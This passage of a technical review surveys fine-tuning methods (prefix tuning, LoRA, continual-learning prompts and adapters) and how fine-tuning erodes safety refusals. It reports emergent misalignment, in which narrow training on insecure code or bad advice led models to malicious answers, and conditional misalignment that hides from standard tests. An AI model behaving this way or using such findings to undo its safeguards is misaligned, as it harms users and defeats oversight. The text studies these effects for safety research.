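Petrov and colleagues tested this on very small transformers. They taught one to sort digits in ascending order and then tried to retrain it for descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy and prefix tuning 0%. They trained another model on four tasks with nothing in the input to show which one to do. A prefix could select any of the four, with 90% to 98% accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix could combine two skills it had already learned, sorting the digits and adding one to each (93%), but couldn't teach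 the model to count how often each digit occurred (1%). A rank-1 LoRA add-on did teach one model to count, with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of parameters scored 0% on that model.

The limit on attention applies within a single layer. A prefix changes that layer's output, so it can change attention in the next layer, though less freely than full fine-tuning can. This may be why *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes changed the attention patterns of large language models considerably, and that longer prefixes changed them more. It concludes that the attention limit doesn't explain why prefix tuning performs badly. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) found a different kind of limit in a model that had learned to predict coin flips for coins of every possible bias. When the coin could have only one of two biases, soft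 prompts improved the model's predictions but could not make them optimal.

By contrast, Hsu and Lai (2026) prove in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a single attention layer with random, frozen weights can approximate any function in a broad class, given the right soft prompt. Each vector in the prompt encodes one example of the function, and attention averages the examples closest to the query. The query is a single token, so there are no ratios among input words for the prompt to change.

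The prompt can become very long, however. With $n$ vectors, the error bound shrinks roughly as

$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$$

where $s$ measures the function's smoothness (at most 1) and $d$ is the number of dimensions in which the input varies. With $s = 1$, halving the bound takes a prompt four times as long in two dimensions and 64 times as long in ten.

Petrov and colleagues think the limits of prefixes could help with safety. A prefix leaves the pretrained skills intact and may be unable to teach the model a completely new harmful one, but it can still bring out harmful skills the model already has. They interpret the success of adversarial prompts as a sign that alignment training hides such skills rather than removing them.

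### Does LoRA forget less?

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) summarize two of the main 2024 studies usually cited as evidence that LoRA forgets less. Biderman and colleagues (2024) trained models on code and mathematics and found that low-rank LoRA learned less of the new domain than full fine-tuning but kept more of the old one. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA adds prominent new directions, called "intruder dimensions", to the weight matrices. Full fine-tuning keeps the matrices much closer to their original structure, so LoRA's changes differ in kind and not only in size.

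Later work suggests that the number of trainable weights is less important. Hoy and Celik cite *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the company Thinking Machines, which found that LoRA closely matches full fine-tuning when the add-on has enough capacity for the amount of data. They also cite *RL's Razor* (2025), by Shenfeld and colleagues, which found that KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, predicts forgetting across different training algorithms. If so, LoRA protects old abilities mainly to the extent that it keeps the model's outputs close to the original's. That would fit Aguilar's result on VGG-8, where a low learning rate with nothing frozen retained more than several partial freezes did.

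Nair and Tao's experiments suggest that the better method depends on the model's size. They trained five models on 10,000 math word problems from OrcaMath and tested them on similar problems. The table shows percent accuracy.

| Model | Before training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2-135M | 6.0 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 11.5 | 9.2 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.0 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
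| OLMo-1B | 7.0 | 10.4 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 18.5 | 24.2 | 22.1 |

Full fine-tuning made the two smallest models worse at the task they were being trained on, but it did better than LoRA on the two largest. Nair and Tao used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, which may account for part of the difference.

They also report an "alignment collapse" in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which they attribute to full fine-tuning overwriting safety and robustness. Their evidence is that the model's accuracy on SVAMP, a set of math problems with tricky wording, fell to 0%. But accuracy was only 2.33% before training and fell to 1% with LoRA, so these math scores provide very little evidence about safety.

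### Refusals with a frozen base

In *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) tested whether an aligned version of Llama 3 would still refuse harmful requests after they trained a LoRA add-on for an unrelated task. They built a set of 10,000 one-line prompts, half of them harmful. After training on ordinary language tasks, the model refused fewer of the harmful prompts and produced more toxic text, both with standard LoRA and with full fine-tuning.

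Freezing the base model doesn't preserve safety by itself. LoRA left all the weights from safety training unchanged, but the add-on still changed how the model behaved. Das and colleagues mention earlier evidence that safety training makes only a small change to a model's weights. If a small change taught the model to refuse, a small add-on may well be enough to undo it.

Their remedy, AlignGuard-LoRA, adds penalties to the training loss. It uses the Fisher matrix, closely related to the score that Aguilar tested, to find directions in which the loss is most sensitive. Das and colleagues then checked that updates along these directions did reduce refusals. In their two-dimensional illustration, the penalty for a change $(\Delta_1, \Delta_2)$ is

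$$9\Delta_1^2 + \Delta_2^2$$

so the same step costs nine times as much in the sensitive direction. The method reduced drift in safety behavior by up to 50% compared with standard LoRA and full fine-tuning, which means that at least half of it remained.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code. Nothing in the examples mentioned the security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, with content ranging from misogyny to an intent to destroy humanity. This is called *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow harmful data leads to broad misbehavior. Drake and Eberstadt put the original rates of harmful answers at roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which Betley and colleagues trained with rank-32 LoRA.

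Turner and colleagues then looked for a minimal case, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and found that a rank-1 LoRA add-on was enough. Such an add-on computes

$$Wx = W_0x + \alpha\, b\,(a \cdot x)$$

so it can only add the fixed vector $b$, in an amount that depends on the single number $a \cdot x$. For a matrix of width 4,096 this takes 8,192 parameters. Turner and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 256, which made the one direction count heavily. Their training data included bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

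Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the design on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They used risky financial advice to train a rank-1 add-on, then asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each. A second model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The rate of misaligned answers rose sharply, as Turner and colleagues had found.

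Rao and colleagues then trained the model on safe advice, and 40 examples seemed to realign it. It also resisted a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

The models gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but showed no strong effect on StrongREJECT, a standard test of how models respond to harmful requests. A company that checked only its model's refusal rate could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

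Drake and Eberstadt found that smaller add-ons caused more broad misalignment when they trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code. The rate of broadly misaligned answers was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. In a separate comparison that pooled four training runs, the rate was 3.4% with rank-32 LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. They suggest that a large update has enough capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, while a small one relies on a direction already present in the model, which helps somewhat with insecure code but also produces malicious answers to other questions.

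This pattern doesn't always hold. The comparison of ranks used only one training run per rank, and the smaller 7B and 14B models stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Even on the 32B model, one of five rank-32 runs showed almost no effect. When Drake and Eberstadt used bad medical advice instead of insecure code, full fine-tuning produced about 22% misaligned answers. A developer can't make fine-tuning safe just by choosing a particular rank, or by choosing between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

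One popular explanation of emergent misalignment is that the training activates an "evil persona" already in the model. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue instead that the effect is ordinary generalization from the training data. Before any harmful training, they measured how close each test prompt was to the average training prompt in the model's internal representations. After the training, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The harm scores came from a judge model and were noisy, with a correlation of about 0.6 with human ratings.

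Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data but not its content, for example by turning medical advice into code, and misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. This seems hard to explain if the training just switches on a general persona. Drake and Eberstadt do have causal evidence for a shared direction, because removing it from a misaligned model cut the misalignment rate from 21% to 10%. But when they steered a 32B model away from that direction during training on bad medical advice, the rate rose from about 19% to 28%. Li and colleagues had a similar failure when they took a direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on medical advice. Blocking one direction is therefore not a dependable safeguard, whichever explanation is right.

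Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied where the misbehavior spreads by training LoRA add-ons on harmful data from three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Misalignment carried over more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. If the expenses assistant learned to give bad advice about hotel claims, its advice about meals would be more likely to go wrong than its summaries of hotel claims.

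Askin and colleagues could usually repair the models by training them on good data from any task, which brought misalignment close to zero on a broad set of prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about such results. It tested three remedies: mixing harmless examples into the training data, training on good examples afterwards, and *inoculation prompting*, which explicitly asks for the bad behavior during training so that the model is less likely to adopt it elsewhere. With any of the three, a model could look aligned on standard tests but still misbehave in contexts that resembled the harmful training data. The inoculation prompt itself could also trigger the bad behavior after training.

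A low rate doesn't rule out other changes either. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways, and that the rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of prompts. This makes the percentages from these studies hard to compare.

Detaching an unmerged add-on that was trained on harmful data is a more reliable repair than further training. It removes everything the data did to the model's weights, including effects that the tests failed to detect.

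## Freezing perception while the system keeps learning

Detaching an add-on also discards any useful skills it contains. Developers who want a system to accumulate skills often freeze its *backbone*, the large pretrained network that supplies features to smaller parts, and train only those smaller parts. The expenses assistant could learn to recognize new kinds of documents, such as parking tickets, while its image encoder stays the same.

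Researchers have mostly studied this with image classifiers, in a setup called *class-incremental learning*. New classes arrive in groups called tasks. While learning one task, the model has no access to images from earlier tasks. At test time, it must choose among all the classes so far, with no indication of which task an image belongs to. The usual backbone is ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with about 86 million parameters, pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. Final accuracy means accuracy on all classes after the last task.

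Freezing the backbone does not by itself prevent forgetting. In *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) divided CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into ten tasks. When they froze the backbone and trained only a classifier on one task after another, final accuracy was 17.72%. Training all the weights on the same sequence of tasks gave 33.61%, and training on all the classes at once gave 90.85%.

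The frozen backbone still produced the same features for every old image, so the damage was in the layer that turns features into classes. Bui, Dang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anchor Behavior, Not Parameters* that such a layer becomes biased toward recently added classes, the only ones in its current training data.

### Classifying by prototypes

One way to avoid this problem is not to train a classifier at all. A *prototype classifier* stores the average feature vector of each class and assigns a new image to the class whose average points in the most similar direction. If $\phi$ is the frozen backbone and class $c$ has $n_c$ training images, then

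$$p_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{x \in c} \phi(x), \qquad \hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_c\, \cos\big(\phi(x), p_c\big)$$

Suppose the assistant's encoder turns each document into two numbers. Two hotel invoices have features (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), so the hotel prototype is (0.8, 0.2). The taxi prototype is (0.3, 0.7). A new document with features (0.6, 0.3) has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the hotel prototype and 0.76 to the taxi prototype, so the assistant files it as a hotel invoice.

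The company now adds parking tickets, whose prototype is (0.7, 0.4). The same document has a similarity of more than 0.99 to it, so the assistant files the document as a parking ticket. If it really is a hotel invoice, the assistant has forgotten something, although no feature or old prototype has changed. This drift can only move documents from old classes into the new one. It can't make the assistant start filing a hotel invoice as a taxi receipt, because the document's scores for those two classes are the same as before.

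The order of learning doesn't matter either, since each average depends only on its own class. *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a prototype classifier called SimpleCIL on ImageNet-R, which shows 200 classes in styles such as paintings, cartoons and sketches. SimpleCIL's final accuracy was 61.28% whether the classes arrived in 5, 10 or 20 tasks. The accuracy of CODA-Prompt, a method that trains prompts, fell from 76.98% with 5 tasks to 70.02% with 20, but it was higher than SimpleCIL's in all three settings. The prototype classifier is very stable, but it can only use distinctions already present in the frozen features.

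### Learning a pool of prompts

Wang and colleagues' method, L2P, trains soft prompts (learned input vectors) to get better results from the frozen backbone. It keeps a pool of prompts, each with a *key*, a learned vector used to look it up. The backbone first processes an image without any prompt, and its output serves as the query $q(x)$. L2P then finds the keys closest to the query, puts the corresponding prompts in front of the image's vectors, runs the backbone again, and passes the result to a classifier.

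Training changes the prompts, the keys and the classifier, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{i \in S(x)} d\big(q(x), k_i\big)$$

where $S(x)$ is the set of selected prompts and $d$ is the distance between a query and a key. Minimizing the second term pulls each selected key toward the images that selected it. For CIFAR-100 the pool had ten prompts, of which each image used five. The prompts and keys added only 46,080 parameters, or 0.05% of the model.

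L2P reached 83.83% on CIFAR-100, compared with 17.72% for the frozen backbone with a naively trained classifier. Most of that improvement probably doesn't come from the prompts. *Adapt before Continual Learning* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a prototype classifier with a ViT-B/16 backbone scored 81.26% on CIFAR-100 without any training.

The pool is more useful when tasks differ greatly. On a sequence of five datasets that included digits, clothing and ordinary photographs, L2P reached 81.14%, while a single prompt trained on every task in turn reached 51.96%. Wang and colleagues found that similar tasks shared most of their prompts, while these five datasets shared fewer.

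*DualPrompt* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a later method, separates general knowledge from task-specific knowledge. All tasks share one prompt, and each task also has its own prompt and key. During training the program is given the task label, so it always picks the right task-specific prompt. At test time it has to pick the one with the closest key.

CODA-Prompt replaces the choice with a mixture. Smith, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *CODA-Prompt*, build each image's prompt from components $P_m$:

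$$p(x) = \sum_m \alpha_m(x)\, P_m, \qquad \alpha_m(x) = \cos\big(q(x) \odot A_m,\; K_m\big)$$

$K_m$ is the component's key, $A_m$ is a learned vector that weights some features of the query more than others, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Unlike in L2P, the classification loss trains all these parameters, including the keys. Before each new task, the program freezes the old components and adds new ones.

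### Retrieving the wrong prompt

Because the backbone is frozen, an old image always produces the same query. After the system learns a new task, that query may still retrieve a different prompt if the new task's key is closer. The parking prototype captured the hotel invoice in the same way, but a wrong prompt can do more harm because it changes the computation inside the backbone. The classifier then receives features it wasn't trained on for that class.

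*Key-Value Pair-Free Continual Learner via Task-Specific Prompt-Prototype* (2026) argues that this kind of key-value matching has two built-in problems. The pool holds the prompts of all tasks, so prompts from other tasks can always interfere, and the number of keys to search grows with the number of tasks.

Mixing doesn't fully solve this. In CODA-Prompt's formula, a new component changes the prompt for every old image where its weight isn't zero, even though the old components are frozen. Guo and colleagues studied the same effect in systems that add a small expert module for each task. A *router* scores each expert and converts the scores into shares that sum to 1. If two experts score 2 and 1 for an old image, their shares are 0.73 and 0.27. If a third expert is then added and scores 2, the shares become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The old experts are unchanged, but 42% of the mixture now comes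 from an expert that was never trained on the image's class.

Guo and colleagues call this *routing drift*. To limit it, they store the average and spread of the router's inputs for each old class, generate artificial inputs from these statistics, and penalize changes in how the router treats them. The target share for any newer expert is zero. On ImageNet-R in ten tasks, this raised final accuracy from 75.20% to 78.62%. They also prove that if the penalty is at most $\xi$, the total routing drift over $N$ old classes is at most

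$$\sqrt{2N\xi}$$

The bound covers routing only on the artificial inputs. Real images may differ from them, and the bound does not limit how much a given change in routing affects the final decision.

*One Adapter, Many Tasks* (Fu, Lou and Yu, 2026) compares the accuracy of its system, FACET, when it predicts each image's task and when it is given the true task. On ImageNet-R split into 20 tasks, accuracy was 79.97% with the predicted tasks and 81.62% with the true ones. Retrieval errors therefore caused a small part of FACET's loss in accuracy, though they may well cause a larger loss in a system that relies more on separate prompts.

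Bui and colleagues avoid retrieval by using one shared prompt. They point out that when the backbone is frozen, only the prompt can change how attention works, so protecting the prompt's effect is enough. Their method, TEA-Prompt, stores statistics of old queries and penalizes changes in the prompt's effect on them, but lets the prompt's parameters change. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, it reached 90.59%, compared with 91.38% for training on everything at once. The penalty contributed only 1.34 percentage points of this. Most of the gain over a plain shared prompt came from weighting parts of the prompt by relevance and rebalancing the classifier after each task.

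### Penalizing change instead of forbidding it

A developer can also leave weights trainable but make it costly to change them. The best-known method is *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017. After learning task A, the system learns task B with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \big(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\big)^2$$

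Here $\theta^*_A$ holds the weights after task A, $F_i$ is the Fisher score of weight $i$ on task A, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. As with AlignGuard-LoRA's penalty, the same change is penalized more for a weight with a higher score. As $\lambda F_i$ increases, the weight comes closer to being frozen. But EWC sets no fixed limit on how far a weight can move, because a large enough gradient from the new task's loss can still change it.

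On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, Wang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 47.01% for EWC and 83.83% for L2P. The gap was far smaller on CORe50, where the classes stay the same and only the conditions change. EWC reached 74.82% and L2P 78.33%, while training on all the data at once reached 82.15%. A penalty like EWC may therefore be a reasonable choice when the assistant has to read the same kinds of documents from a new scanner, but a poor one when it has to learn new kinds of documents.

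The same idea works for prompts. In *Is Parameter Isolation Better for Prompt-Based Continual Learning?*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) share one pool of prompts across all tasks and make smaller updates to the prompts that earlier images used most. They interpret this as a penalty that grows with a prompt's past use. The smaller updates raised final accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 88.56% to 93.86%. Discouraging the router from overusing popular prompts helped about as much, and the two changes together reached 95.02%. The best method with separate prompts for each task reached 94.48%, so the case against isolating tasks is fairly weak on this dataset.

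### Adding new modules for each task

*Progressive neural networks*, a 2016 design from DeepMind, avoid overwriting altogether. After each task, the developer freezes the whole network and adds another one, called a column, beside it. The new column can take the old columns' features as input but sends nothing back to them, so every old column is an isolated core. The old behavior is preserved exactly, provided the system uses the right column for each task. The drawback is that the system grows by a full network with every task.

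With adapters, this requires far fewer resources because the tasks can share one frozen backbone. Fu and colleagues compared several such methods with prompt pools, using a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger version of ImageNet. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that earlier image classifiers often misclassified, and OmniBenchmark-1K is large enough to divide into 200 tasks. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

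| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | ImageNet-R, 20 tasks | ImageNet-A, 10 tasks | OmniBenchmark-1K, 200 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2P (prompt pool) | 79.19 | 55.78 | 41.71 | 45.25 |
| DualPrompt (shared and task prompts) | 84.89 | 61.77 | 41.67 | 45.62 |
| CODA-Prompt (mixed prompts) | 86.44 | 64.68 | 42.73 | 47.56 |
| APER (adapter trained on the first task only) | 87.45 | 64.33 | 49.57 | 61.53 |
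| SD-LoRA (merged LoRA add-ons) | 88.01 | 75.26 | 55.96 | did not converge |
| MOS (one adapter per task) | 90.19 | 77.93 | 59.12 | 63.51 |
| MIN (one module per task) | 92.12 | 78.08 | 64.32 | 62.50 |
| FACET (one shared adapter) | 92.27 | 79.97 | 64.87 | 65.95 |

APER does surprisingly well on the longest sequence, which has 200 tasks. It trains only on the first task, then freezes everything and classifies by prototypes, yet it beats every prompt pool by about 14 points or more and comes within 2 points of MOS. When a system will receive many small updates, freezing its features can work better than changing them slightly each time.

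Separate modules also slow the system down and add many parameters. With 200 tasks, MOS took 5.7 seconds to process a batch of 32 images, while FACET took 0.04 seconds. MIN trained 1.8 billion parameters in total, about 21 times as many as the backbone has.

FACET trains one adapter on every task, which would normally cause severe forgetting. A plain shared adapter reached only 48.75% accuracy on ImageNet-R split into 20 tasks, with the backbone frozen throughout. Fu and colleagues made the adapter's output depend on the predicted task, which raised accuracy to 60.02%. Accuracy rose to 78.23% when they also kept a frozen copy of the previous adapter and penalized differences between its outputs and the current adapter's under old task settings. The two adapters are compared only on new images, so the protection could be weaker when new images look very different from old ones.

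These numbers are hard to compare across papers. For L2P on ImageNet-R split into ten tasks, Lu and colleagues report 71.91% and Guo and colleagues report 62.72%, although both used ViT-B/16 with the same two stages of pretraining. That difference is larger than the gaps between many of the methods, so a developer should rely mainly on comparisons within a single paper.

### When the backbone doesn't fit the new data

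A fixed backbone works well if the new classes resemble its pretraining data. Lu and colleagues list the accuracy of a prototype classifier on a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K and never adapted. It scores 86.73% on CUB, a set of 200 bird species, and 81.26% on CIFAR-100. It does much worse on datasets further from ordinary web photographs, scoring 54.55% on ImageNet-R, 53.59% on ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions and settings) and 49.44% on ImageNet-A.

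The obvious remedy is to adapt the backbone first and freeze it afterwards. APER does this once. Lu and colleagues' method, ACL, does it before every task. It computes the prototypes of the new classes with the old backbone $\phi$, then trains the adapted backbone $\phi^*$ for one pass through the data to minimize

$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi^*(x), p_y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(\phi^*(x), p_j)/\tau\big)}$$

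where $y$ is the correct class and $\tau$ is a constant. Each image's features move toward the prototype of its own class and away from the others. ACL then freezes the backbone while the classifier and any prompts or adapters learn the task.

On ImageNet-R split into ten tasks, ACL raised the prototype classifier's accuracy from 61.35% to 73.93%, while the best version of APER reached about 70%. On ImageNet-A, accuracy was 49.24% without adaptation, 51.74% with the best version of APER and 56.88% with ACL. ACL usually improved prompt and adapter methods too, but on ObjectNet it lowered the accuracy of MOS from 62.75% to 60.06%.

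The two methods differ greatly in how much they limit drift. APER's perception is fixed from the second task on, while ACL freezes its backbone only within each task, so the backbone has changed ten times after ten tasks. A developer who insists on fixed perception after the first adaptation gives up roughly the extra 4 or 5 points on these datasets.

Lu and colleagues do prove a bound on how far ACL moves the features:

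$$\mathbb{E}\|\phi^* - \phi\|^2 \le 2\big(\mathbb{E}\|\phi^* - p_y\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\phi - p_y\|^2\big)$$

The bound is loose. If every image's features have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the prototype both before and after adaptation, the bound still allows the average similarity between old and new features to be as low as 0.6. It also averages only over images from the new task, so it gives no guarantee for the old receipts whose treatment the company wants to preserve.

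### Which layers to train

Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022 why adapting a whole network can harm it. Fine-tuning usually starts with a randomly initialized classifier on top of good pretrained features, and the classifier's early errors distort those features. The features of training images change together with the classifier, but those of unfamiliar images change less, so the classifier no longer fits them. Across ten datasets, full fine-tuning was on average 2% more accurate on familiar data than training only the classifier, but 7% less accurate on shifted data. Training the classifier first and then the whole network was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on both kinds of data.

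ACL's results fit this explanation. Its prototypes give the backbone a sensible target from the first step. When Lu and colleagues replaced ACL's loss with an ordinary classification loss, accuracy fell with every continual learning method they tried.

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022), Lee and colleagues found that the best layers to train on a small amount of new data depend on how the data has changed. Training the first layers worked best when the images were corrupted, for example by blur or noise. Training the middle layers worked best when the classes stayed the same but contained new subtypes, and training the last layer worked best when the relation between features and labels had changed. In each case, training only the best-suited layers matched or beat training the whole network. By this rule, the expenses assistant should adapt its first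 layers to a blurry new scanner and its last layer to a new filing scheme.

Later work on prompts gives weaker support for choosing particular layers. Li and colleagues got 79.02% on ImageNet-R with prompts in layers 1 to 4 and 78.61% with prompts in layers 5 to 12. Using a single layer lowered the score by about 2 points, whether it was the first or the last. *GAP-Prompt* (Dang, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network to set how strongly the prompts apply at each layer for each image. It reached 87.29% on CUB-200, compared with 88.00% for training on all the data at once. Lu and colleagues found that adapting the whole backbone consistently beat adapting only small modules, even when the modules were trained for longer.

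Training the layers that are most useful for adaptation may also cause the most drift. Training the first layers changes the input to every frozen layer above them, so a fix for blurry scans can affect how the assistant reads clear ones. Training only the last layer leaves all the features unchanged.

### Insulating a robot's perception

Robots that follow spoken or written instructions often combine a vision-language model, trained on images and text from the web, with an *action expert*, a smaller network that produces continuous movements. The action expert starts with random weights. If the developer trains the two together, the gradients from its early errors can damage what the vision-language model has learned, much as a randomly initialized classifier distorts pretrained features.

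The robotics company Physical Intelligence addressed this in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). The action expert reads the vision-language model's features, but the training program blocks its gradients from reaching that model. In symbols, the action is

$$a = g\big(\text{sg}(f(x))\big)$$

where $f$ is the vision-language model, $g$ is the action expert, and $\text{sg}$ passes its input through unchanged but stops the gradient.

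The vision-language model still learns, however, from web data and from robot movements written as discrete tokens, which are similar to the text it already predicts. Physical Intelligence found that freezing it completely worked poorly because its pretraining had not taught it what a robot needs to perceive. With insulation, the robots learned faster and followed instructions better than when the action expert's gradients could reach the model. Insulation protects perception from damage by those gradients, but perception can still drift through the model's own training.

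### What a fixed encoder constrains

If the expenses assistant's encoder is completely fixed, the company can store the features of every old test receipt. After an update, it only needs to rerun the later modules on the stored features, and any changed decision must come from those modules. Prompts or adapters inside the encoder remove this advantage because they change the features.

Freezing an encoder also makes its blind spots permanent. If a genuine receipt and a forged one produce identical features, no later module that receives only those features can learn to tell them apart. The company would have to change the encoder or give the assistant another source of information, such as the hotel's booking record.

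A fixed encoder also does not constrain the later modules, so the assistant may still learn to approve a correctly read €480 hotel bill without checking the hotel limit.

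## Freezing the layers that carry refusal and other safety behavior

If an employee asks the expenses assistant to write a fake hotel invoice, the core model should decline, because its developer trained it to refuse harmful requests. Das and colleagues found that later training on ordinary tasks can weaken that behavior.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, collected 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 rate the models' answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. They trained two models for one pass on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fraud and economic harm were among the categories where safety consistently weakened most, which matters for an assistant that pays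 claims. Adding 500 examples of safe behavior to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate only to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did not lower it further.

Harmless data doesn't always do this much damage. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to classify news articles and measured *attack success*, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. Attack success on HarmBench, a standard test, rose only from 7% to 8%. When 5% of the training examples were harmful, it rose to 93%.

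### Finding the parts that matter for refusal

If refusal depends on a small part of the model, a developer could freeze that part and train the rest. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, looks for such a part by comparing how a model represents different queries. Let $h_\ell(q)$ be the model's internal state at layer $\ell$ for query $q$. For ordinary queries $a$ and $a'$ and a malicious query $m$, the quantity of interest is the gap

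$$g_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[\cos(h_\ell(a), h_\ell(a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\cos(h_\ell(a), h_\ell(m))\big]$$

The gap is close to zero in the lower layers, so the model processes both kinds of query alike there. The gap widens quickly from somewhere in the middle layers. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports the same pattern in every safety-trained model it examined.

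The gap gives only a rough range of layers. To find the ends of that range more precisely, the method, called safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), scales the weights of candidate layers up or down and checks how often the model wrongly refuses harmless questions. According to *Surgery* (2026), this identifies layers 6 to 12 of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. SPPFT then freezes those layers and trains the others.

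Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, score each layer separately. They multiply its weights by $1+\alpha$ and then by $1-\alpha$, count the refusals in each case, and compute

$$k_\ell = \frac{R_\ell^{+} - R_\ell^{-}}{\alpha}$$

If strengthening a layer by 10% gives 60 refusals and weakening it by 10% gives 40, its score is (60 − 40)/0.1 = 200. In Llama 3, layer 13 scored highest. It is just outside SPPFT's range, though the search started at layer 11. Strengthening some other layers makes a model refuse less, so *SLDR* (2026) measures the direction of each layer's effect as well as its size.

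Li and colleagues use the most sensitive layer to filter training data, rather than freezing that layer. They rank examples by whether their representations at that layer look more like harmful answers or more like refusals. Training Llama 3.1 on 1,000 random Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 3.5% to 18.5%. Training on the 1,000 examples ranked closest to harmful answers raised it to 39%, although they also came from an ordinary dataset.

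In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for parts much smaller than a layer. These *safety neurons* are rows or columns of a weight matrix that matter for every harmful query in a collection. Their method for later fine-tuning, RSN-Tune, separates safety neurons from the neurons that support the model's general abilities.

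If safety has a fixed location, different sets of harmful prompts should lead to the same place. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, gave several of these methods ten sets of prompts each and measured how far the ten resulting regions overlapped:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|R_1 \cap \dots \cap R_{10}|}{|R_1 \cup \dots \cup R_{10}|}$$

A value of 1 means that all ten regions are identical. Most settings gave values between 0.28 and 0.72. The measure is strict, because a weight counts as shared only if all ten sets of prompts select it. But the overlap fell much further after the researchers removed the parts that also mattered for ordinary questions. For safety neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat, it fell from 0.62 to 0.16, so general ability probably accounted for much of the overlap. The researchers couldn't reproduce the published safety layers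 on any of the four models they tried.

### What happens when those layers are frozen

Freezing can help even if the safety layers are located imprecisely. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, which proposes a competing method, compares SPPFT with plain fine-tuning on three harmless tasks: judging sentiment, sorting news and solving math problems. For Llama-2-7B, SPPFT cut the average share of unsafe answers to malicious prompts from 52.45% to 24.52%. It also cut average task accuracy from 85.04% to 70.25%, mostly because accuracy on the math problems fell from 70.81% to 38.32%.

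Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, ran a harder test in which some or all of the training examples were harmful requests with harmful answers. They used six models from four families and counted explicit refusals of harmful prompts from the AdvBench collection.

The researchers first located refusal by *clean-state patching*. After training had stopped a model from refusing, they ran it alongside the original model on the same text. At one chosen layer, they replaced the damaged model's internal state with the original's at every step, then let the damaged model's later layers finish the computation. Llama-3.1-8B refused at most 5% of the prompts when the original's state was inserted at layer 12, but 77% to 91% when it was inserted at layer 15. The other models showed a similar jump, at a depth that varied by model.

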